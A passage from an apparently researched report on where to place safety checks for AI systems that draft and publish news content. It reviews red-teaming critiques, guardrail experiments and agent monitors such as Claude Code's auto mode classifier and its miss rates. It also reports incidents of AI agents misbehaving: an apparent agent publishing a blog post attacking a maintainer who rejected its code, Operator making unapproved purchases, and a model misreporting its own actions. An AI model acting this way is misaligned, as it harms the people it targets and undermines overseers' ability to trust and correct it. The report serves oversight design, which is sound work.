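Feffer and colleagues found this conflict of interest throughout red-teaming. A company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, and outside testers who do recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. All six exercises in the study found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

The study also found no common standard for reporting. Only three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful outputs, and none gave its full cost. Outsiders often could not tell whether developers had fixed the faults. In one case, researchers told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI made changes only after the researchers published their paper 90 days later.

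Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming can become "approval-stamping", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance without saying what it found or fixed. They say that treating red-teaming as an answer to every AI safety concern verges on "security theater". Residents would learn little from an announcement that 50 experts had tested a council chatbot unless they also knew which harms the experts had looked for and what happened to any faults they found.

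Six publicly reported exercises, all from the first years of generative AI, can't show how often companies privately delay or cancel models. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that a developer will sometimes withhold one, but news reports attribute that decision to internal tests and do not show that red-teaming in particular was responsible. Feffer and colleagues also found that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They object mainly to treating red-teaming as proof of safety.

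Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaking private information. They think this emphasis on disputed harms wastes effort and encourages models to refuse harmless requests. But a publisher can't avoid disputed harms, since it has to decide what to print about them.

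They propose questions for developers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for the fixes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the broader criticism that testers concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect red-teaming's older purpose of questioning whether a proposed solution is suitable. For the news site, that would include asking whether a searchable set of minutes might serve residents better than a chatbot.

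### Testers and moderators

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare red-teaming with the early years of content moderation, when social media companies relied on their own engineers' judgment and often underestimated harms to women and minorities. AI companies likewise do much of their red-teaming in private, so outsiders can't easily see which harms they overlook.

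Companies use employees, contractors, crowd workers and volunteers for red-teaming. Employees may understand the model but be unable to refuse an assignment or discuss it publicly. Outsourced workers often have less job security and fewer protections. In 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers tested language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference. They brought a wider range of backgrounds than most company teams, but any fixes depended on the companies' goodwill.

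Red-teaming and content moderation both expose people to disturbing material, which has left some moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers also have to imagine the harm, and may spend hours thinking like a harasser or a child abuser. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. They acknowledge that little research exists on how red-teaming affects the people who do it, so the comparison with moderators is a reason for concern but doesn't show how much harm red-teaming does to them.

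Automated testing could reduce this exposure, but *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that it may also weaken people's ability to oversee the work. Gillespie and colleagues add that automation could make the remaining human testers less visible, and so less likely to get support. It would be reasonable for software to run the repetitive trials and for people to choose which harms to test and judge doubtful results. Those people would also have the right to decline a subject.

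### China's thresholds

China has set numerical standards, whereas many developers choose their own. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk and mainly concerns public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

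| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | Reject the source if over 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | At least 96% pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each medium | At least 98% pass |
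| Model outputs, checked by people and separately by software | 1,000 questions for each check, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% pass in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The limits for data sources and the 90% pass rate for outputs are requirements in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods for assessing a service.

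The 90% threshold applies to test questions that target the listed risks, and the standard measures what the model produces before any later processing, such as an output filter. The threshold therefore does not mean that one in ten ordinary answers may be harmful, and the result is closer to a measure of the model's training than of how often harmful content reaches users.

Chance also affects whether a model near the threshold passes. A model that truly fails 11% of such questions has about a 17% chance of passing one test of 1,000. If its provider could run the test four times with fresh questions and report the best result, the model's chance of passing would be just over half.

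A model can also pass overall while failing every question about one type of harm. The bank needs only 20 questions about using a person's likeness without permission. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of these. A model could fail all 10 and still pass, because the threshold allows 100 failures. A council concerned about fake portraits would need a separate threshold for that category.

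The refusal tests improve on a test of harmful outputs alone because a model that refuses everything fails them. The questions a model should answer include some on subjects that a cautious developer might otherwise block entirely, such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history. The standard also requires providers to reassess a service after important updates, and its appendix calls for updating the question banks at least once a month.

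Precise thresholds leave open whose definition of harm to use. The first category of risk includes violence and terrorism, but also content that incites subversion of state power or harms the national image, so a high pass rate may partly reflect the suppression of political criticism. CSET, the American research centre that published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies and how quickly they update their models.

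## Experiments that compare checks at different stages

Testing a finished model measures how often it fails, but not whether checking the request, the sources or the finished item would have prevented the most failures. Researchers compare these checks by giving an AI system the same tasks several times with different checks switched on. A full comparison of early and late checks needs four conditions: no added checks, only an early check, only a late check, and both. Several published experiments leave out one of these conditions.

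### Invented claims in AI-edited résumés

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tested a three-stage system in which an AI model rewrites a résumé to suit a job description, writes interview questions based on the new résumé, and gives feedback on the candidate's answers. If the model invents a certificate while rewriting the résumé, it may later write an interview question about it.

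The experiment used ten fictional résumés, each paired with two job descriptions. Every job description included a trap, a requirement that the candidate did not meet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed each of the 20 pairs three times under each of three conditions, for 180 runs in total. In the baseline, the stages ran automatically with an ordinary prompt. The second condition added a prompt guardrail, an instruction that forbids certain content (here, unsupported additions and inflated qualifications). The third used the ordinary prompt but added human checkpoints, where production stopped until a reviewer had corrected the text.

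A model from another company then compared each résumé with a list of the candidate's true claims and counted the unsupported ones.

| | Unsupported claims per résumé | Résumés with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.80 | 96.7% |
| Prompt guardrail | 0.92 | 50.0% |
| Before the human checkpoint | 6.88 | 96.7% |
| After the human checkpoint | 2.82 | 75.0% |

The guardrail removed 86% of the unsupported claims, but half of the résumés still had at least one, and candidates would not know whether theirs was affected. With either safeguard, the résumés kept more than 99% of the candidates' genuine claims.

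The human reviewer's success depended on the kind of error. The reviewer caught all six names that the model invented for résumés that originally had none. But the reviewer restored only 12 of 22 dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" before a skill, and removed only 133 of 244 plausible new claims, or 54.5% in each case. Dropped qualifiers are harder to notice than invented names because a sentence still reads well without the qualifier.

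Takano concludes that the two safeguards complement each other, partly because the human checkpoint eliminated invented identities, a guarantee that "no prompt achieved". However, the résumés written under the guardrail also had no invented identities, and no dropped qualifiers. They contained 40 plausible new claims, compared with 111 after human review. Human review did slightly better on the traps, with one of 57 résumés claiming the missing qualification, compared with three of 57 under the guardrail. So the guardrail was at least as good against most kinds of error, although the difference in the share of résumés with an error (50% versus 75%) was not statistically significant.

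### What the résumé experiment leaves open

Comparing the same résumés before and after review isolates the reviewer's effect well. The guardrail comparison also isolates the guardrail's effect fairly well, since only the prompt changed. Comparing the guardrail with the checkpoint is harder, because the guardrail is an automatic instruction given before writing and the checkpoint is a person working afterwards. Any difference between their results could come from the timing or the kind of check.

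The checkpoint is a late-stage review for a candidate who is about to send off the résumé, but it is also a process-embedded check on the interview questions, because it can remove an invented certificate before the model writes a question about it. Takano reports only the errors in the résumés, so the published results don't measure how many bad questions the checkpoint prevented. They are better evidence of how well a person can correct a document than of the benefit of correcting it early.

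The only reviewer, Takano, had also designed the experiment. Takano had a list of the candidate's true claims and a checklist that ended by comparing the résumé with the job requirements, where the traps were. Few editors have such a complete record or know so well what to look for. However, Takano had no software to highlight changes from the original, which might have exposed the missing qualifiers. Takano also approved one résumé without editing it, contrary to the protocol, and introduced an error into another that had none.

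The counts also depend on the AI judge. Takano checked 20 of its verdicts and, after looking again at the disagreements, found 18 correct. The mistakes concerned borderline embellishments, so the number of plausible new claims is among the least certain figures.

The experiment had no condition with both the guardrail and the checkpoint. If the reviewer had removed each kind of error from the guardrail's résumés at the same rate, about 0.4 unsupported claims per résumé would have remained. The figure could be higher, because claims the model makes despite an explicit ban may be harder to spot, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. It could be lower, because the reviewer would have more time for each error. Takano plans to test the combination next.

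A newer model, Claude Fable 5, still made unsupported claims in 18 of 20 résumés with the ordinary prompt, averaging 4.65 per résumé. Takano did not test either safeguard on that model.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found a larger effect from a system with several human checkpoints. AI agents carried out social science research, from choosing a question to writing the paper. Without human involvement, 72% of runs had a critical failure. The rate was 16% when people approved the question, the method and the publication, but this version also replaced the AI-written data-processing code with fixed programs. A further 80 runs suggested that the people and the fixed programs each helped. The main experiment introduced all three human decisions together, so it can't show which stage mattered most.

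### Four checks on an AI research assistant

A deep research system is an AI agent that plans an investigation, searches the web and writes a report. DeepResearchGuard adds checks on the request, the plan, the sources and the finished report. Each check can stop the work or revise the material, and low-confidence cases go to a person.

In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested multi-stage guardrails on 828 requests, 200 of them acceptable. They used OpenAI's o4-mini model to run an ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system with different parts removed.

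| Checks in use | Successful defence | Gain in percentage points | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41% | – | 13.73% |
| Request | 45.06% | 12.65 | 6.39% |
| Request and plan | 48.43% | 3.37 | 6.51% |
| Request, plan and sources | 50.12% | 1.69 | 6.75% |
| All four | 53.73% | 3.61 | 6.51% |

The request check produced more than half of the total gain, but it was also added first, and the order affects how much gain is attributed to each check. Suppose a request check would stop 60 of 100 harmful reports, an output check would stop 70, and 55 of these are the same reports. Together they stop 75. If researchers add the request check first, its measured gain is 60 and the output check's is only 15. If they add the same checks in the reverse order, the output check's gain is 70 and the request check's is 5.

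Huang and colleagues always added the checks in the same order, so the output check's 3.61 points are what it added after the other three. The result doesn't show how an output check would have performed alone. The ablation covers five of the 16 possible combinations of the four checks. Testing all 16 would show how each check performs alone and how much it adds to any combination of the others.

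The definition of "successful defence" also complicates the results. The unguarded system could succeed only by refusing a risky request, while the guarded system could also succeed by revising something. About a third of the risky requests were merely garbled, badly formatted or too large. Tidying up a garbled question counted as a defence, so some of the request check's gain had little to do with harm.

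The percentages probably understate both the successes and the wrongful refusals. They match whole numbers of requests out of about 830, which suggests that Huang and colleagues divided by all the requests instead of by only the risky or only the acceptable ones. If so, the full system defended against about 71% of risky requests and wrongly refused about 27% of acceptable ones. The results would stay in the same order, but the higher rate of wrongful refusals would change how a publisher judged the system.

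A separate test used 50 cases with sources rewritten to include harmful content such as scams and malicious downloads. The source check detected at least one bad source in only 12% (o4-mini) to 35% of cases, depending on the model. Even when it detected a bad source, it still passed the source to the report writer, with a warning and a minimum score.

The 1.69-point gain may therefore be small because this particular check was weak, not because checking sources is unimportant. The main set of requests also tested mostly for faults in the request itself, so the source check had less to find. A news site worried about an invented survey would need a test that pairs a harmless request with a false survey.

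The added protection made runs longer, with the o4-mini average rising from 3.0 to 8.0 minutes. People reviewed some of the uncertain decisions, mostly about sources, but across all the models they disagreed with the system only once or twice per full run of the benchmark.

### Reviewing only the doubtful answers

A publisher could save time by reviewing only the items that an earlier check leaves uncertain. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, November 2026) tested this approach with Jev, a model that estimates the probability that a statement or judgement is true. Jev scored each request for harmfulness. The system blocked requests that scored 0.9 or more and answered those below 0.3 without further review. For the requests in between, a small language model wrote an answer, and Jev then scored the answer.

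The test used 720 requests labelled harmful and 250 harmless requests, many of which sounded alarming. Adding output review reduced the number of harmful requests the system answered from 47 to 40, but increased the number of harmless requests it refused from 4 to 10.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari applied both policies to the same stored answers, so their comparison isolates the effect of the output review well. The review separated good answers from bad poorly. It stopped 19% of the 36 answers to harmful requests that it examined and 14% of the 43 answers to harmless requests. Another 11 harmful requests scored so low at the start that their answers skipped the review.

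One likely problem is that Jev received each answer without the question. It blocked an answer about how to choke an opponent in judo, perhaps because the answer alone looked like advice on hurting someone. But the 19% figure may understate the review's recall, since an answer to a harmful request can be harmless. One of the researchers read 40 answers that the unprotected model had given to harmful requests and found that six were safe.

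A better-adjusted request filter did as well without any output review. When the system blocked every request that scored at least 0.765, it again refused 10 harmless requests but answered only about 33 harmful ones. With adjusted thresholds for both checks, it answered about 28 harmful ones, but the researchers had chosen those thresholds using the same requests they tested them on. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the requests and tested them on the rest, the best policy used no output review.

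Cognetti and Krishnamachari did not report how output review would perform alone. They scored all of the model's 774 answers that were not refusals, so anyone with those scores could calculate this without running the model again.

### Testing early and late checks separately

In *SAFESHIELD* (October 2026), Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary gave 400 harmful requests to a small language model with an input check, an output check, both or neither. The table shows how many requests produced an unsafe response in each condition.

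| | Without output check | With output check |
|---|---|---|
| Without input check | 66 (16.5%) | 27 (6.75%) |
| With input check | 1 (0.25%) | 1 (0.25%) |

The output check alone reduced unsafe responses by 59%, and the input check alone reduced them by 98%. Using both checks reduced them no further than the input check alone. If researchers had only compared the full system with a version without the output check, they might have concluded that the output check did nothing.

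The input check had an advantage because every test item was a harmful request. If a reporter makes a harmless request and the model invents a quotation, an input check has nothing to detect. The table also gives no false alarm rate.

A related experiment by Zhou and colleagues did include harmless requests. They kept the input check running but stopped it from blocking anything, so protection came only from the model's own refusals and some of the output checks. The number of harmful requests that got through rose from 37 to 92 out of 200, while wrongful refusals fell only from 20 to 19 out of 200. In this case, the early check greatly reduced harm and caused almost no extra refusals for legitimate users.

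The researchers also tested whether a late check needs evidence from earlier stages. The system answered 200 questions using retrieved passages, and the output check compared each answer with those passages. When the researchers withheld the passages from the output check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. It mostly failed by blocking too many answers. Its blocking rate rose from 5.5% to 34.0%, while the answers it released were about as faithful as before. Similarly, an editor without the recording of a council meeting might reject accurate quotations because they can't be confirmed.

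An older study also included all the necessary conditions, but its test was too easy for a useful comparison. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) tested safeguards for a chatbot that supports people with eating disorders. The American charity behind the original Tessa had suspended it in 2023 after it gave weight-loss advice. On 50 harmful prompts, strict instructions in the chatbot's prompt stopped 11 and a keyword filter stopped 26. An AI check on the output stopped all 50, as did the combined checks. The AI input check stopped 50 according to the results table, but 47 according to the text.

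When one check already stops everything, adding another can't improve the score. Stopping 50 out of 50 is also consistent with a true recall of only about 94%. Reddy and Reddy also tested 50 safe prompts but did not report how many each method blocked.

### An experiment that could settle the comparison

The table shows which conditions each study reported.

| Study | Early check only | Late check only | Both | Effect on acceptable content |
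|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takano | Yes | Yes, for the résumé | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cognetti and Krishnamachari | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, 400 requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reddy and Reddy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these experiments reported everything needed, and none measured harm to an actual audience. A better experiment could use about 2,300 article briefs from the news site, each with its recordings, documents and pictures. The AI system would write two versions of every article, one with early checks and one without. The early checks would screen the request, verify the sources and allow only quotations that matched a transcript.

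Independent assessors would record the faults in each draft. An editor would then approve, correct or block it, and the assessors would examine the result. Assessing each draft before and after review would produce all four conditions from two sets of drafts, much as Takano's before-and-after comparison did.

If the articles were independent, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in escapes from 2% of articles to 1% with 2,300 articles per condition. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take only about 430 articles per condition. But raising the fault rate to save money would make the editors' task unrealistic, because they would find faults more often than they do at work.

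The experiment should use at least 30 editors, none of whom helped design it. No editor should see both versions of an article, and neither the editors nor the assessors should know which drafts had early checks. The assessors should work from the full sources rather than rely on an AI model used in one of the checks.

If the early checks take two minutes of staff time per article, a system with both checks has an advantage simply because people spend longer on each article. To control for this, the researchers could give editors two extra minutes to review half of the unchecked drafts. This would show whether a site with a fixed amount of staff time should spend it on early checks or late review, though the experiment would need more articles to give a precise answer. Another group of editors could review drafts without the source records, to measure how much late review depends on those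 records.

An experiment should include faults from different stages. Some requests should be harmful, some should be harmless but lead to false sources, and some should have sound sources but a high risk of invented quotations. Researchers should publish the results for each kind separately, because a test made up only of harmful requests favours an input check. Several briefs should also share the same false survey, so that researchers can measure how far it spreads.

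For each condition, the researchers would count the harmful articles that were published, weighted by severity, the acceptable articles that were blocked, and the hours of work. If late review alone let through about as few harmful articles as both checks together, the early checks would mainly be saving work. If early checks alone did as well as both, the site could do less final review. If the combination did clearly better than either check alone for the same hours of work, that would justify keeping both.

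The main experiment would take about 1,100 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for one person, if each of the 4,600 drafts took ten minutes to assess and four and a half minutes to edit. The editors and assessors would share this work, and assessing the editors' changes would take additional time.

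## AI agents that produce and publish content on their own

Besides drafting content, some AI agents email people for information, buy pictures, send the finished piece to thousands of readers and start on the next issue. OpenAI launched one such product, an always-on assistant called a dot, in September 2026. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that a dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* lists content creation among its uses, such as turning an interview transcript into show notes and social media posts.

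### One issue of a newsletter

Suppose the news site uses an agent to produce a weekly council newsletter for 20,000 subscribers. The agent reads council documents, emails people for comment, writes three short items, makes a chart, buys a photograph, sends the newsletter and posts about it on social media. One week it misreads a scanned report on the closed pool and records a repair bill of £2.4 million instead of £240,000.

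| Time | What the agent does | Where the false figure goes | Can the site undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads the report and takes notes | Into the notes | Yes |
| 9:20 | Emails a councillor for comment | Into a question about the bill | No |
| 9:40 | Writes the items and makes the chart | Into the headline, text and chart | Yes, until the agent sends them |
| 10:00 | Buys a photograph for £15 | Nowhere | Only if the seller gives refunds |
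| 12:00 | Sends the newsletter | To 20,000 inboxes | No |
| 12:05 | Posts about it on social media | Into the post | Partly, because people may have copied it |
| Next week | Reads the old issue for background | Into the new issue's notes | Yes, if someone spots the mistake |

The error enters once, at 9:00, and by noon it is in the notes, an email, a headline, an article, a chart and a social media post. The following week, the agent may find the figure in both its notes and its old newsletter and treat it as confirmed by two sources. The site can prevent this by making the agent trace every fact to an original document, never to its own work.

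An action is irreversible if nothing the site does later can put the people affected back where they were. Edits to a private file are reversible as long as the software keeps old versions, but sending an email is irreversible, even if the sender follows it with a correction. The 9:20 email also reveals to the councillor what the site is working on, and apologizing for the wrong figure won't undo that.

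### Many releases in one task

Late-stage review is simplest when there is one finished item and one release. For the newsletter, the obvious time to review is just before noon. An editor who found the mistake at 11:55 would protect the subscribers, but the agent would already have asked the councillor about a bill that doesn't exist.

Each action that affects someone outside the site is effectively a release, so the last useful check has to come immediately before each one. There may be no final release to wait for, because if the agent also answers readers' replies, it could send 200 more messages that afternoon and still be working when the next issue is due.

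A program can make some of these checks, such as comparing an email address with a list of approved contacts or a price with a budget. Earlier checks remain useful, since comparing the figure with the scanned report at 9:00 would have protected both the councillor and the subscribers.

### Harmless steps and clean results

Checking each step separately can miss harm that arises only when the steps are combined. Suppose the agent is writing a profile of the councillor. It finds the councillor's street in a public register, a picture of the house in an old property listing, and a public post about the family being abroad until the 14th. An editor might allow any one of these in an article, but burglars who read all three in one profile would know which house is empty.

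Spending rules have the same weakness. If the agent needs approval only for purchases over £20, it can buy forty photographs at £15 each and spend £600 without approval.

Checking only the result has the opposite weakness. While researching the newsletter, the agent might send a whistleblower's document to the council's press office to ask whether it was genuine, and still produce an accurate and fair text. The editor would see no sign of that message in the newsletter. The editor also would not know if the agent had taken a plausible figure from a parody website. DeepResearchGuard's check on sources was meant for problems like the parody figure, but that system only wrote reports and did not contact anyone.

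### Monitors that read the record so far

A monitor could address both weaknesses by reading the record of what the agent has done before allowing its next action. Anthropic built a monitor like this for Claude Code, an agent that writes software. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or refuses most of the actions that users would otherwise have to review themselves.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It skips read-only actions and file edits inside the project folder, which users can review and reverse. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program would do, not just the command that starts it.

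An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, which treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. The classifier therefore checks the instructions when the first agent sends them. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews that agent's full history of actions, and if it finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

Anthropic does not show the classifier the agent's own explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Including them made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced its judgement. A version that saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

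In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the system had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The system missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A classifier could similarly mistake an editor's instruction that the newsletter agent "sort out the pictures" for permission to pay for them.

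Anthropic did not report how the classifier would perform if it saw only the current action, so these results don't measure how much the record helps. The classifier also can't see what the agent has read, so it can't compare the £2.4 million with the scanned report. It might stop an email to the wrong person, but the site would need a different check, with access to the sources, to stop a false figure.

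### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reports that the account, which appeared to be an AI agent running on software called OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. The post accused him of gatekeeping and said he had closed the proposal because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" (quoted by 404 Media).

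The agent's proposed code could not enter matplotlib unless a maintainer accepted it, and the maintainers could have reversed the change later. But the agent could apparently publish a blog post attacking a named person without anyone's approval.

Proposing code, writing a blog post and replying with a link are all ordinary actions for an agent, so a monitor that checked each step separately might have allowed them. A monitor that checked the whole record could have detected that the post was about someone who had just rejected the agent's work. It would still have needed a rule for such cases, such as holding any post that criticises a private individual until a person has read it.

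Shambaugh could learn of the post quickly because the agent linked to it in its reply, but the post was already public. Ars Technica then made a second error when it covered the episode and attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh.

It is unclear how independently the agent acted. 404 Media calls it an "alleged AI agent" and says that a lot of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from humans posing as AI. If a person told the agent to write the attack, an approval step controlled by that same person would not have stopped it. The company hosting the blog might have stopped it in either case, but only by reviewing posts before publication, which few hosts do.

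### Procedures and an AI boss in Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Like an agent that publishes content, Claudius dealt with the public and made commitments that were awkward to withdraw. It ran the shop alone in the first phase and did badly financially.

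In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and procedures. Claudius could now send payment links and collect a customer's money before ordering an item. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything, which was one of the more useful changes. Both are process-embedded checks, since they apply before Claudius commits the shop to a purchase or a price.

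Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, "Seymour Cash", as the shop's chief executive. According to The Decoder, its job was to set business goals and approve strategies. After that, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour Cash also refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently. But Anthropic did not think pressure from the chief executive had helped much. As with TikTok's removal figures, the number of refusals doesn't show how many bad requests got through.

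The shop became profitable in the second phase, but Anthropic had also switched to more capable models and opened new locations, so the results can't show how much either change contributed. There is still good reason to prefer a firm procedure where possible. Requiring customers to pay first protects the shop even when Claudius misjudges them, whereas a supervising AI has to make its own judgement and may share the mistakes of the agent it supervises.

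For the newsletter, a program that blocks each issue until every figure links to its source would be the equivalent of payment in advance. Asking a second AI whether the issue looks ready is more like appointing Seymour Cash, the AI manager in Anthropic's Project Vend. The program can't check whether a source supports the figure, so the site also needs some judgement.

Andon Labs now uses a similar hierarchy in other businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that when its café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed people by phone and made offers on its own. At its San Francisco shop, an agent hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay. This limits how much the agent's mistakes can hurt the people it hires, though it doesn't make the agent any better at hiring.

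### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

An editor reviewing a long task will often begin with the agent's own account of it. Suppose an agent writing a newsletter can't open the council's minutes, relies on a rival site's article instead, and reports only that the newsletter is ready. The editor will probably assume the agent used the minutes.

The editor can't assume that a newer model will give a more reliable account of its actions. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, had done worse than its predecessor on an evaluation of how it reported them.

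The site shouldn't rely only on instructing the agent to mention every obstacle it met, even though that would be easy to do. Half of the résumés written under Takano's prompt guardrail still contained an unsupported claim.

The software that runs the agent can make its own list of obstacles, because it records every file that failed to open and every page that failed to load. Editors will stop reading the list if it is too long, so the site could show only the failures that affected a source named in the plan. It could also make the agent wait for a decision when an essential source is missing. The list would not include the misread repair bill, because the agent opened that file successfully.

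### People who approve almost everything

Many agents ask the user for permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But about 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that agents use to control a computer.

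Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier. Anthropic reported the totals and the two disagreements in the table, and the other two figures are calculated from them.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
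|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The share of dangerous commands the testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

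The study may understate how well people review commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and most developers would probably be more careful with their own. Anthropic, which sells the product, did not report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this experiment. Still, only the classifier caught 800 of the commands, and that difference is too large to dismiss.

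Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the people or tasks in the two groups may have differed.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they at least seem to be reading it. For the newsletter, an editor could approve a plan that lists the stories, the people the agent will contact and a spending limit. Software could then check that each action stays within the plan.

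OpenAI has also replaced some permission requests with an automated check in Codex, its coding agent. When Codex wants to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work safely, a separate agent considers what the user intended and what the action might do. Anthropic warns that its own classifier is not a substitute for careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences. Sending an email to 20,000 people seems to be such a case.

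### What OpenAI's agents ask before they send or buy

Mistakes by OpenAI's earlier agents show why it introduced confirmations. OpenAI tested Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, on 100 sample tasks. Sherwood News reports that Operator made a consequential mistake in 13 of them, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI said its safeguards reduced the error rate by about 90%, which would leave mistakes in a little over one task in 100. After its release, Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist, which AARP describes as a case of the agent going "rogue".

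The agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025 asked for permission before what OpenAI's announcement called "actions of consequence", such as making a purchase or sending an email. On certain websites, it also required the user to watch it work.

Dots give users more control over when the agent has to ask for approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what a dot can do on its own, and describes custom rules and a separate check before the dot acts. When a dot looks for ways to help in the background, its tools can read information but not change it. OpenAI's examples of sending and buying still involve approval. Reynar describes an early tester's dot that noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that the price of a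 recently bought television has dropped by $300, and starts a refund request after the user agrees.

A user who loosens the rules to avoid interruptions has fewer chances to catch a mistake. Approving access is also different from approving an action. Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. Once the user approves the login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

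If the news site let an agent sign in to its mailing service in this way, it should not treat the login approval as permission to send. The site should require a new approval for every issue, and the request should show the full text and the number of recipients, because the editor can't check either from a button labeled only "Send newsletter?"

### Where to put the newsletter's checks

The site can decide where to check the agent by considering whether an action is reversible, how many people it reaches, and how easily someone would detect a fault. A check is worth making before an action if:

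chance of a fault × recall × loss that a later correction can't repair > cost of the check

The loss depends on all three considerations. It is close to zero for a change to a private draft and grows with the number of people affected and how long a fault goes unnoticed.

Suppose 5% of actions are faulty, a check catches 80% of them, and an editor costs £40 an hour. A one-minute check of a £15 photograph costs about 67p and prevents an expected loss of at most 60p, so a spending limit makes more sense if only money is at stake. A ten-minute review of the newsletter costs £6.67, which is worthwhile if an average faulty issue would do more than about £167 of damage that the site can't repair. One false accusation against a councillor could easily do that much damage.

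| Action | Reversible? | Reach | How a fault might come to light | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a fact | Yes | Everything based on it | Someone opens the source | Compare it with the source immediately |
| Editing the draft | Yes | Nobody yet | A later check | None |
| Emailing someone | No | One person | The recipient complains | Approved contacts only, and an editor reads the message |
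| Buying a photograph | Often | The site's budget | The bill or a licence dispute | A spending limit for the whole issue, and approved suppliers |
| Sending the newsletter | No | 20,000 people | Readers notice some faults | An editor approves the text and recipients |
| Posting on social media | Partly | Possibly more than 20,000 people | Readers notice some faults | An editor approves it with the newsletter |

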